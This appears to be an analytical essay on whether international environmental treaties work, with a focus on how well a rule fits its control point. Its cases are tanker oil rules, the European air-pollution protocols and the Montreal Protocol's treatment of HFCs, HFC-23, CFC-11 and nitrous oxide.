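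This design is particularly attractive for the theory of fit because the various tuna rules act on different control points. A quota applies to the catch, a closed area to where boats go, and a limit on effort to the fleet. Mitchell used tuna to illustrate the method and did not report results. Even a clear result might not apply to pollution, where the sources and the ways of observing them differ.

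### A review of treaty evaluations

For a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues collected existing statistical evaluations of multilateral treaties instead of asking experts for scores. Poirier said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

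*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the findings for policymakers. Trade and finance treaties consistently made measurable progress towards their aims, but the team found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some evaluations pointed to harm, including an increase in child labour associated with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

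The lack of a measurable effect doesn't prove that the environmental treaties failed, since many may lack rigorous studies, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. To combine very different outcomes, they also converted the estimated effects to Z-statistics, dividing each effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A Z-statistic reflects how clearly researchers detected an effect more than how large it was. A 5 per cent fall in pollution with a standard error of 1 percentage point has a Z-statistic of 5, while a 30 per cent fall with a standard error of 20 points has one of 1.5.

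The experts behind the International Regimes Database were more optimistic. They thought the regime had a large influence in 52 of the 80 instances in which states met or exceeded its requirements. They may have given too much credit to regimes they had spent years studying. Statistical evaluations that compare members with non-members can instead underestimate a regime's influence, because when almost every country has joined a treaty, few non-members are left for comparison.

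Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results in the review. Poirier defined it as the possibility that a court, committee or other legal authority would impose a specific sanction or other consequence. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. As the inspection example in the previous section implies, oversight alone may achieve little, because even frequent inspections do not deter cheating if there is no penalty for it.

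The team planned to compare treaties by enforcement and policy field before doing the analysis, as its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows. This makes it less likely that the researchers tried many comparisons and kept the striking ones. But the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, which is broader than Poirier's later definition, and the result may depend on which definition is used. Endogeneity is also a concern, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

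Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement provisions. Fit could explain this for trade, because governments set tariffs themselves and exporters notice quickly when a foreign customs office charges too much. But powerful businesses also support trade treaties, and trade flows are easier to measure than outcomes such as respect for human rights. The review can't distinguish between these explanations.

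Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, which fits Barrett's model, in which a treaty can sustain only a few members. Estimated effects were also larger when evaluations measured them from a treaty's signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, but the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign treaties whose demands they were about to meet anyway.

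Even if enforcement helps, negotiators might avoid it for fear that countries will refuse to join. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on how many countries ratified. Specific obligations reduced the number, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased it. They concede that the hardest problems may never be negotiated or may fail to produce a treaty. Their study also measures participation rather than effectiveness, and a treaty can attract many members without solving the problem it addresses.

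### The missing measure of fit

The Oslo-Seattle project measured the difficulty of the problem and the capacity of the regime. Breitmeier and colleagues' analysis of the larger database added the depth of the rules, whether they were binding, the approach to compliance and the regime's contribution to knowledge. Hoffman's team compared policy fields and accountability mechanisms. None of these studies measures instrument fit directly, because none records what share of the harm passes through the control point. Two regimes with equally demanding rules and equally powerful supporters would look the same in the models, even if one regulated the main source of a pollutant and the other a minor one.

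Later datasets mostly record whether a treaty has a certain feature. Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features* lists one that covers 266 agreements, of which 65 per cent have a secretariat and 50 per cent require periodic scientific review. Adipudi and Kim (2024), in *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, use similar information to model a network of 378 environmental treaties. They assume that a treaty's capacity is proportional to

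(M + B) × (1 + m + j + p + q + f)

M is the combined GDP of the members and B is the treaty's budget, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms m, j, p and q show whether the treaty has a scientific body, a secretariat, an information exchange and a compliance or enforcement mechanism, respectively, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The last term, f, is a flexibility score of up to 1.5.

In Adipudi and Kim's model, a treaty with every design feature has 6.5 times the capacity of one with none, given the same members and budget. The budget hardly matters in practice. It adds 0.000174 for the UN climate convention, while membership adds 0.714 for the biodiversity convention even without the United States. The formula leaves out the problem a treaty addresses, so a secretariat adds as much to a treaty on a few factories as to one on millions of farms. Adipudi and Kim present the model as work in progress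 and want to estimate what treaties could achieve if members fully implemented them. They derive their results from assumptions about design and don't test whether the treaties worked.

The 2026 study of Mexican fisheries described earlier relates a kind of fit to outcomes, but for local fishing organisations. For treaties, the International Regimes Database may be the best starting point. Its protocol lets coders treat parts of a regime separately when those parts deal with different sources of a problem or have different regulatory targets. Coders also record how many nations were important in causing the problem. But nations are the wrong unit for judging an instrument, because a country with one chemical plant counts the same as a country with a million farms.

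Researchers could score each of the 92 elements for coverage, number of actors, observability and ways around the rule, using only information available when governments adopted the rules. Because the elements come from just 23 regimes, a test based on these scores could detect only a strong effect of fit.

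## Ship oil and European air pollution under different rules

The rules on oil from tankers come close to the like-for-like comparison that Mitchell recommended, because the same governments regulated the same harm in two ways. The European air pollution agreements are a looser match because each dealt with a different pollutant, although largely the same governments took part.

### Discharge limits and tanker equipment

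Tankers used to discharge oil into the sea routinely. Some oil clings to the tanks after unloading, and the empty ship needs seawater as ballast to stay stable on the way back. The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) traces the practice to early tankers, which mostly carried light refined products. These evaporated quickly, so crews rinsed the tanks with water, dumped it at sea and filled the same tanks with ballast. Separate ballast tanks were almost unknown until after the Second World War. By then tankers were carrying more and more crude oil, which evaporates less easily, over long distances.

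The first international rules, agreed in 1954, limited the concentration of oil in the water that ships discharged near coasts. Governments later capped the total oil a ship could discharge on each voyage at one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity, so a tanker that could carry 150,000 tonnes could discharge at most 10 tonnes. Oil companies supported this cap because they thought the earlier limits were impossible to meet and expected a cap to cost them less than compulsory equipment. Because they owned the cargo, they also wanted independent tanker owners to save the oil instead of pumping it overboard.

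These limits were very hard to enforce. A crew could discharge oily water at night, far from any inspector. If a patrol aircraft spotted a slick, someone still had to prove which ship had left it and how much oil the discharge had contained. The country where the ship was registered was often responsible for prosecuting, and it had little reason to do so.

In the 1970s governments added rules about the ship itself in a convention known as MARPOL. Large new tankers had to have *segregated ballast tanks*, which hold only seawater. The convention also introduced *crude-oil washing*, in which the crew cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of water. Barker and Allsop, in *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures*, report from BP's shipping company that this greatly reduced the oil left on board and stopped sludge from building up. A 1978 conference accepted crude-oil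 washing as an alternative to segregated ballast on existing tankers, so their owners could keep their full cargo space.

In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), Mitchell compared the two kinds of rule and found much higher compliance with the equipment requirements. By 1991, 98 per cent of tankers built after 1982 had both segregated ballast and crude-oil washing, and 94 per cent of those built before 1980 had at least one of the two. There is no equally good figure for the discharge limits because nobody could track what crews did at sea, but indirect evidence pointed to frequent violations.

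An owner could evade the equipment rule only if a shipyard built a substandard ship, a classification society (a private body that surveys ships) certified it, and an insurer covered it. Even then, a port inspector could check the certificate and the tanks, and the port's government could detain the ship. Detention is expensive because a detained tanker earns nothing. In terms of the deterrence condition given earlier, the equipment rule raised both the chance of getting caught and the penalty.

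In another 1994 article, Mitchell argues that the rules coerced compliance by preventing most violations. A crew with separate ballast tanks has much less oily water to get rid of, so compliance depends less on the captain's honesty. Deterrence may therefore not have been the main reason the rules succeeded.

### Other explanations for the tanker result

Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences in wealth or in general respect for treaties can't explain the gap in compliance. Mitchell also points out that both rules gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. Owners installed segregated ballast tanks even though the tanks took up space that could have carried oil. Their compliance with such a demanding rule matters for the argument of Downs and colleagues that governments comply with treaties that require little.

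Higher oil prices are another possible cause, because they make it worthwhile to save oil. They could explain why some owners adopted crude-oil washing, which recovers oil they can sell, but they don't explain segregated ballast well, because it reduces cargo space and recovers no oil.

American power is a more serious rival explanation. In earlier work on the same history, Mitchell (1993) describes how leadership passed from Britain, which had mild commitment and moderate influence, to the United States, which had far more of both. The U.S. Coast Guard assessed a plan to extend its segregated-ballast requirements for new tankers over 70,000 deadweight tons to foreign ships carrying oil to or from American ports. An owner who expected to lose access to those ports without segregated-ballast tanks had a reason to install them whatever the treaty required.

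But the United States also wanted crews to obey the discharge limits, and its power was of limited use there because its officials couldn't see most violations. American pressure explains well why governments adopted the equipment rule, but it explains the difference in compliance between the two rules only together with the fact that port inspectors can see a ballast tank.

Compliance with the equipment rule also doesn't guarantee a cleaner sea, because crews on properly equipped ships can still pump out oily residues, and ballast tanks of this kind do nothing about the bilge water of other ships. Conditions for the rule were also unusually favourable, since large tankers are few, expensive and long-lived, and must enter port to do business. An equipment rule for small fishing boats would have none of these advantages.

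### Sulphur, nitrogen oxides and organic compounds

In the 1960s, scientists began to connect sulphur emissions in continental Europe with acid lakes in Scandinavia. European and North American governments responded in 1979 with the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set out general principles. Binding targets came later in separate protocols, which each government could accept or refuse.

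The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from their 1980 level by 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 was much less demanding on nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain. Parties only had to bring emissions back to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. In the Geneva Protocol of 1991, most parties promised to cut emissions of volatile organic compounds by 30 per cent by 1999. These compounds react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form ozone near the ground, which harms people and crops.

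The three pollutants come from very different sources. Murdoch and Sandler's 1994 working paper, *A Tale of Two Collectives*, gives figures for 1980. Power plants produced about 47 per cent of sulphur emissions, industry another 37 per cent and vehicles less than 4 per cent. For nitrogen oxides, vehicles and other mobile sources accounted for 54 per cent and power plants for 24 per cent. Volatile organic compounds come from a wider range of sources, including household products, road traffic and the loading and storage of crude oil.

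If concentrated sources make a treaty easier to carry out, sulphur emissions should have fallen most readily, and the raw figures are consistent with this. According to an official review of the protocols, reported by the trade publication edie in *EUROPE: air pollution falls significantly since 1990*, Austria, Finland and Sweden had cut their sulphur emissions to less than a fifth of the 1980 level. Ireland, France, the United States, Italy and Spain, all parties to the nitrogen protocol, had not cut their nitrogen oxide emissions at all. However, the two targets were very different, and a country could meet the nitrogen target without any cut.

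Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in the journal version of *A Tale of Two Collectives*, tried to explain the contrast with data from 25 European countries. They treated each country as a single decision-maker that chooses how much to cut emissions based on its income, the cost of cutting and what its neighbours do. The model performed well for sulphur but less well for nitrogen oxides. They suggest that a government can act as a single decision-maker when the polluters are a few power companies, but not when the polluters are millions of drivers.

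The working paper covered 26 countries. About 65 per cent of the estimated coefficients in its sulphur models were statistically significant, compared with less than 23 per cent in its nitrogen models. Richer countries cut more sulphur but less nitrogen, probably because traffic grows with income. Countries with more political freedom also cut more sulphur, but not more nitrogen. Murdoch and Sandler think voters in free countries can push a government to clean up its power stations, while drivers can use the same freedoms to resist controls on their cars.

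In its forecasts for 1992, the sulphur model predicted a change in the wrong direction for Greece, Ireland, Spain and Turkey. The nitrogen model also got the direction wrong for four countries, so the sulphur model's better fit to past data didn't clearly make its forecasts more accurate.

The pollutants also differ in more than the number of polluters. Sulphur tends to fall closer to its source. Belgium emitted 226,000 tons in 1985, of which 42,800 tons (19 per cent) fell on Belgium itself. Nitrogen oxides travel further, so a country that cuts them gives more of the benefit to others. Scientists were also less certain about the damage from nitric acid. Sulphur was thus a more benign and better understood problem, as well as one with fewer polluters, and we can't tell from the comparison how much each advantage contributed. The comparison is harder still because governments may have agreed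 to a weak target for nitrogen because they expected cars to be hard to control, which is the endogeneity problem again.

### Testing the protocols against non-members

Economists have also compared countries that ratified a protocol with countries that didn't, because comparing two pollutants doesn't show what would have happened without the protocols. The usual method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in non-parties' emissions from the change in parties' emissions. If parties cut emissions by 10 per cent and non-parties by 4 per cent, the estimated effect is a cut of 6 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the protocol, emissions would have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

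Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, compared 18 European parties to the Sofia Protocol with seven non-parties. They found that the parties cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 2.4 per cent a year more, or roughly 11 per cent over five years. Before adjusting for income, population and other characteristics, the estimate was 3.4 per cent a year. The version published in 2005 put the effect at about 2.1 per cent.

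Bratberg and colleagues used a small and unusual comparison group that included Iceland, Turkey and Romania. The average party had more than twice the income per head of the average non-party. They found nothing in the earlier emissions data that contradicted the assumption of equal trends, but they acknowledge that their results depend on it.

The results for sulphur are much less stable. In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) studied 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced emissions by around 3 per cent a year and its successor, the 1994 Oslo Protocol, by around 4 per cent. In the published article, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) used the same number of countries and the same years but found no significant effect of either protocol. The published model allowed each country's emissions to follow their own curved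 trend.

Such trends are meant to remove declines that were already under way, but they can also remove the effect of the treaty. Suppose a country's emissions are level until it joins a treaty and then fall steadily. A curve fitted to the whole period will match much of the fall, so the estimated effect of the treaty will be small.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each party with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mix of non-parties whose earlier emissions had followed a similar path. A global database going back to 1970 allowed the mix to include countries outside Europe. Isaksen left out Germany and the countries most affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union, because their industries had changed drastically for reasons unrelated to the protocols. Ten years after the start date chosen for each protocol,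 the parties' emissions were lower than those of their synthetic counterparts by 22 per cent for sulphur, 18 per cent for nitrogen oxides and 20 per cent for volatile organic compounds. The journal version, Isaksen (2020), also concludes that all three protocols cut emissions well below what they would otherwise have been.

The table shows Isaksen's estimates for the year in which each target fell due.

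| Protocol | Target | Actual change among parties | Change in the synthetic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki (sulphur) | 30% below 1980 by 1993 | −49% | −27% |
| Sofia (nitrogen oxides) | No higher than 1987 by 1994 | About 0% | +20% |
| Geneva (volatile organic compounds) | For most parties, 30% cut by 1999 | −37.5% | −20.5% |

Emissions under the Sofia Protocol ended where they began, so the protocol looks like a failure if one considers only the actual change. Compared with the estimated rise of 20 per cent, it did about as well as the sulphur protocol.

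### Was sulphur falling anyway?

Sulphur emissions in many countries were falling before governments signed the Helsinki Protocol in 1985. Murdoch and Sandler found that at least seven countries, including Austria, France and Sweden, had cut their emissions by more than 30 per cent by then. They suspect that once enough countries can meet a standard, governments write it into a treaty and the others catch up later. Policies with other aims also reduced emissions. In the 1970s, for example, France started a large programme of nuclear power stations, which emit no sulphur, mainly to depend less on imported oil.

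Isaksen's results confirm part of this objection. The synthetic comparison fell by 27 per cent, so more than half of the parties' 49 per cent cut would have happened without the protocol. The disagreement is again about NR, the performance without a regime in Young's formula for effectiveness. Isaksen estimates NR at 27 per cent, while the null result of 2011 implies a figure much closer to 49.

Isaksen's own estimate depends heavily on the choice of start date. The calculation starts in 1980, just after governments signed the convention. If it starts in 1987, when the Helsinki Protocol entered into force, the effect on sulphur disappears. Isaksen's explanation is that governments knew from 1979 that sulphur was the convention's main concern and may have started cutting emissions early. Isaksen also mentions the opposite interpretation, that countries with falling emissions were more willing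 to ratify.

The second interpretation is hard to dismiss. The calculation starts in 1980 but sorts countries by a choice they made in 1985 or later, when they already knew how their emissions were developing. Britain and the United States, which often serve as comparison countries for sulphur, had also joined the 1979 convention. If the convention alone had caused the early cuts, one would expect similar cuts there. In Isaksen's favour, the estimated effect, averaged over 1980 to 1994, grew from 18 to 28 per cent when the comparison group excluded all members of the convention, as one would expect if the convention had also influenced members that stayed out of the protocol.

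The method also does little to account for fuel switching. Fossil fuel dependence has only 0.5 per cent of the weight in selecting a country's synthetic match, and Isaksen uses only the 1980 figure. A country about to replace its oil-fired power stations could therefore be matched with a synthetic counterpart that was not about to do so.

The Oslo Protocol faces a similar objection. In *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjotta (2003) used a numerical model to calculate how far each country would cut sulphur from self-interest alone. They concluded that the protocol's targets did not go far beyond those cuts. This result depends on their estimates of costs and damage, and it concerns what governments promised rather than what they did.

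The Helsinki Protocol probably contributed to the fall in sulphur, but nobody has measured its contribution reliably. The evidence that the nitrogen protocol had an effect is somewhat better. Bratberg and colleagues' estimate of about 11 per cent over five years matches Isaksen's almost exactly, although the two studies used different data and methods. But not every analysis of nitrogen oxides has found an effect.

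### How governments reached the cars

Isaksen's estimates of 22, 18 and 20 per cent don't support a simple version of the theory of fit, which predicts that the sulphur protocol, with its few large sources, should have worked much better than the other two. The margins of error are also wide. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 27 per cent for sulphur and from 3 to 27 per cent for volatile organic compounds.

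The theory does better if one looks at where governments can control pollution instead of at its source. A European directive required every new car sold from 1993 to have a catalytic converter, a device that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Car companies could fit the device in the factory, and officials could test a model before it went on sale, so governments didn't have to supervise millions of drivers. As with the tankers, they regulated equipment they could inspect in advance. Young and colleagues' general point about matching rules to problems thus depends on where a product can be checked as well as on where the pollution comes out.

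It is less clear that the Sofia Protocol led to these measures. Its text calls for emission standards and for making it easier to use cars with catalytic converters, and Isaksen thinks it reasonable to assume that the international negotiations contributed to the European directives. But the European Community adopted its directive on large power plants on 24 November 1988, just over three weeks after the Sofia signing, so officials must have been working on it well before the signing. The protocol and the directive may both have resulted from the same pressure within Europe.

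### Why there are so few matched cases

By comparing rules within a single regime, Mitchell could show that tanker owners ignored one part of it while obeying another, and could trace the difference to particular people, such as the surveyor who withholds a certificate. A statistical comparison of many regimes might show that the tanker regime did well and contained demanding rules, but it couldn't show this difference in compliance. Mitchell's comparison is therefore stronger evidence about how fit works than any correlation in the databases of Breitmeier and colleagues or the Oslo-Seattle team.

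Such cases are rare because governments seldom keep two instruments in force against the same harm. When one fails, they tend to replace it, and then researchers can only compare different periods. Good records are also uncommon. Shipping registers list the equipment of individual tankers, but no register lists the nets on every fishing boat. The shortage of non-members mentioned earlier also limits studies of the air pollution protocols.

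Even the tanker case isn't an experiment, because governments turned to equipment rules after roughly two decades of experience with discharge limits. The people who wrote the equipment rules knew how owners had evaded the discharge limits, and some of the later rules' success may come from that knowledge. A government regulating a new technology for the first time would have to choose its control point without such experience.

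## What the ozone treaty could and could not take on

Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, have applied it, or considered applying it, to gases from very different sources. This makes it possible to compare how one largely unchanged institution handles different problems. If fit matters, the treaty should do well with gases that suit its instruments and worse with others, even with the same members, staff and fund.

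### Lists, caps and trade limits

The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the early 1970s scientists began to worry that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could damage it. Governments agreed in 1985 on a convention that provided for research but required no cuts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The Montreal Protocol followed two years later and began with a 50 per cent cut in five CFCs and a freeze on three halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals.

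The treaty controls only the chemicals that its members have put on a list. For each one, a country must keep both its production and its consumption below a cap. Consumption has a special definition:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70 tonnes. Its officials can get all three figures from factories and customs offices, so they don't need to know how many refrigerators are leaking. The consumption cap also applies to countries that import all the chemicals they use. Since a shipment should appear in the records of both the exporter and the importer, a discrepancy can reveal smuggling or a false report.

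The formula works because most of these chemicals eventually escape into the air. The main exception is a chemical that a factory turns into something else, such as a plastic. The treaty exempts these raw materials, known as *feedstocks*, on the assumption that very little of them leaks.

Members also restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside the treaty, the kind of penalty Barrett thought believable. In 1997, for example, members banned trade in the pesticide methyl bromide with any country that had not accepted the amendment controlling it. Members that break the rules can also face trade limits. In 2025 the members suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading in one group of chemicals.

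Developing countries got extra time to comply, and since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid the additional costs of doing so. Expert panels advise the members on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) relies on more than 150 volunteers, including employees of chemical and drug companies, who know which substitutes work and what they cost.

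All 198 members accepted the original limits, and world production of the ozone-depleting chemicals under control has fallen by more than 99 per cent.

### HFCs: a climate problem with familiar suppliers

Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete it. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

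Although a climate convention already covered HFCs, governments added them to the ozone treaty in October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, after seven years of negotiation. Their legal justification was the 1985 ozone convention, which obliges members to protect health and the environment and mentions changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

The Kigali Amendment cuts each country's production and consumption of HFCs in steps from a baseline:

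| Countries | First limits | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| A smaller group of developing countries, including India | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the amendment's tenth anniversary, argues that the ozone treaty's limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' controls on emissions, because substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs. A government can enforce a production limit by counting what leaves the factory, whereas to enforce an emission limit it would have to estimate the leaks from every air conditioner in the country.

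HFCs also had the same makers and users as the chemicals they replaced. The officials who issued import licences for HCFCs could do so for HFCs, and the same technicians would service the new equipment. The treaty's members therefore had to create little beyond a phase-down schedule.

The results so far are encouraging. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment, and almost all of those with targets had met the first one. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. However, the decline covers only one year, and the figures come from the Secretariat, which administers the treaty and has an interest in its success. Its note compares the agreed cuts with a projection in which emissions almost triple between 2020 and 2050, but some governments might have restricted the gases anyway, as with European sulphur.

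A suitable control point also doesn't guarantee an ambitious target. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay that argues for expanding the treaty, cites an estimate that full compliance would cut HFC emissions to 56 per cent below their 2010 level by 2050. Scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5°C require a cut of 75 to 80 per cent.

Production limits also don't control the gas already inside equipment. An air conditioner from 2020 may still be leaking in 2035, and such equipment has millions of owners. Because these sources are so diffuse, the treaty loses most of the advantage it had in regulating production. The Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 developing countries make inventories of this gas and plan how to collect and destroy it.

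### HFC-23 and the missing 10,000 tonnes

HFC-23 needed a different rule from other HFCs from the start. It has few commercial uses, and most of it forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for fluoropolymers such as non-stick coatings. According to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, and the gas stays in the atmosphere for 222 years.

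A cap on sales does little to control HFC-23, because hardly anyone wants to buy it. The Kigali Amendment therefore requires members to ensure that, from 2020, their factories destroy the HFC-23 they generate "to the extent practicable".

According to the members' own reports, this has worked very well. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) puts the 2024 totals at 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 generated by factories and 1,003 tonnes released, or about 4 per cent.

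Scientists can check this total by measuring how much of the gas is in the air and calculating how much the world must have emitted. For each year from 2022 to 2024, they estimate about 14,000 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000. TEAP looked for other sources, such as leaks during the production of plastics, and estimated that they add 500 to 2,500 tonnes. This brings the known total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes and leaves about 10,000 tonnes unexplained, far more than the uncertainty in the measurements. TEAP now questions whether the members' reports cover all sources.

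An independent study reached a similar estimate of emissions. Its lead author, Ben Adam of the University of Bristol, told Inside Climate News that countries were not destroying the gas "even though they should and have the means to" (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*). There is strong evidence that emissions exceed the reported amounts, but the published totals are not enough to identify who is responsible. But emissions have fallen from a peak of 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019, so the new duty may have had some effect.

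These results are hard to explain with a theory of fit based only on the number of polluters. In 2023 ten members, with the European Union counted as one, reported on just 52 facilities. An inspection team could visit all of them in a year. If having few sources were enough to make a gas easy to control, HFC-23 should be among the easiest.

Destroying the gas costs money and earns nothing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a factory is doing it. A factory may own an approved incinerator and leave it switched off. Compliance depends on what the operator does every day, so the rule is more like the old limits on tanker discharges at sea than the later requirement for separate ballast tanks. There are also no customers who would notice if the gas disappeared. If all of the missing 10,000 tonnes came from the reporting factories, they would be releasing nearly half of what they say they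 generate, but the generation figures are voluntary and may also be incomplete.

Better monitoring would help locate the emissions. Scientific advisers have identified ten possible sites for new measuring stations in five regions with poor coverage, including southern Asia and the Middle East. But at a meeting in July 2026, Saudi Arabia and India stressed that hosting a station was voluntary and that the stations would not be used for enforcement.

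The members met again in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted a decision on HFC-23 that encourages countries to share emissions data from observations voluntarily and asks the scientific panel for further analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host new stations, so they took no decision on monitoring. They also did not agree on measures to strengthen import licences and combat illegal trade. The poor fit between the rule and HFC-23 is therefore partly a choice, because the members know they lack a way to observe individual factories and have not yet agreed to create one.

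### Why CFC-11 was easier to trace

An earlier discrepancy had a better outcome. In 2018 scientists reported that the world was emitting about 67,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a chemical for making foam that the treaty had already phased out. Old foam still leaked CFC-11, but emissions should have been falling. Instead, annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012.

*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* reports that measurements of CFC-11 emissions pointed to eastern Asia, and that the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China's foam industry. China quickly began a nationwide enforcement effort. By 2019 world emissions had fallen to about 45,000 tonnes a year, which suggests that most of the illegal production had stopped. The episode still added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to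 the atmosphere from 2012 to 2019, and more remains in the foam.

In both cases, air measurements revealed a problem that the members' reports had missed. But CFC-11 is a product that somebody had to sell, so investigators could look for the foam companies buying it. The violation was also easier to establish, because the treaty had ended production for foam and a factory making CFC-11 for that purpose was breaking the rules. By contrast, a factory that makes HCFC-22 may be doing so legally, and its owner can argue that it has destroyed as much HFC-23 as was practicable.

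The CFC-11 case also shows that producers can evade the treaty's best control point. Despite the licences, caps and annual reports, illegal production went on for years before anyone outside noticed.

### Nitrous oxide, the gas from the fields

Nitrous oxide, which the ozone treaty does not control, is a harder test. Tonne for tonne it does only 1.7 per cent as much damage to ozone as CFC-11, but people emit it in enormous quantities. The *Global Nitrous Oxide Assessment*, published in 2024 by the UN-backed Climate and Clean Air Coalition, concludes that current emissions of nitrous oxide can destroy about as much ozone as current emissions of all other ozone-depleting substances combined. This is partly a result of the treaty's success, because nitrous oxide's share of the damage grew as emissions of the other gases fell.

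Most of the nitrous oxide that people cause comes from synthetic fertiliser and manure, when soil microbes convert some of the nitrogen into the gas. Nobody makes or ships this gas for sale, so a treaty has no production to cap or shipments to license. The emissions also depend on how each farmer works. The remedies in the CCAC assessment include testing the soil before adding nitrogen, spreading fertiliser in several smaller doses and changing what cattle eat. Inspectors would find it very hard to check any of these on millions of farms.

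Farm emissions therefore do badly on two of the questions about control points, because they come from many actors and are hard to observe. The treaty's usual instruments would also cover them poorly, since none of the gas from fields leaves a factory or passes through customs.

At the July 2026 meeting in Bangkok, Lesotho proposed that the treaty's expert panels assess nitrous oxide, arguing that it was the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's control. Lesotho did not propose any limits. It withdrew the proposal immediately after presenting it, because the African countries wanted to consult further among themselves. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026* (2026) reports that a "heated debate" followed anyway.

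Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and several others, argued that developing countries were already devoting much time and money to the treaty and that a new commitment could put this work at risk. They also said that many of these countries depend on agriculture and that other conventions were better suited to the problem. The Ozone Secretariat's official report of the meeting records a more specific worry that limits could raise the cost of growing food. One delegate said he could never agree to new commitments outside the treaty's scope.

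It is doubtful that nitrous oxide falls outside the treaty's scope. Ferris (2025), a lawyer who favours controls, points out in the presentation *Ozone Governance and Nitrous Oxide* that the 1985 convention names nitrous oxide as a gas that affects ozone. The Montreal Protocol also lets its members decide which substances to add. The legal obstacle is therefore smaller than the objectors suggested, but members would still need a way to control the gas once they had listed it.

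Ferris also offers methyl bromide as a precedent, since farmers used this pesticide and the Multilateral Fund paid to train them in alternatives. But methyl bromide is made in factories and sold in containers, so governments could restrict the supply without monitoring farmers. It is therefore a poor precedent for regulating a gas that forms in the soil, though a good one for regulating farm chemicals. Even the controls on methyl bromide are incomplete, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that its concentration in the air has stopped falling because it is still used to treat traded goods for pests.

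Russia raised a different objection, that the 1979 air pollution convention already covers nitrous oxide. This seems to confuse nitrous oxide with nitrogen oxides, which are different gases and the ones that the convention's Sofia Protocol deals with. Russia also denied any connection between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone, which contradicts both the CCAC assessment and the text of the 1985 convention.

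### Starting with the acid plants

Some nitrous oxide comes from factories that make nitric acid, mainly for fertiliser, or adipic acid, mainly for nylon. Switzerland mentioned these sources in July and said they could fall within the treaty's scope. The European Union, Britain and South Africa joined it in welcoming further discussion.

Advocates of controls mainly propose starting with industrial by-products. EIA's 2026 article *Climate, ozone and nitrous oxide* recommends that members ask for a special report and then control these emissions first, as they began with a few CFCs in 1987. It estimates that this could prevent emissions equivalent to 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. Equipment that removes nearly all of the nitrous oxide already exists, is cheap by the standards of climate policy and doesn't require major changes to the production process.

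The proposal fits the treaty much better than regulating farms would, but it would not address most of the harm. The CCAC assessment estimates that ambitious action in industry would do as much for the ozone layer as preventing 160,000 tonnes of CFC-11 emissions, which is near the lower end of the estimates for the illegal CFC-11 episode. The gain is worthwhile but small for a gas that now does as much damage as all the others together.

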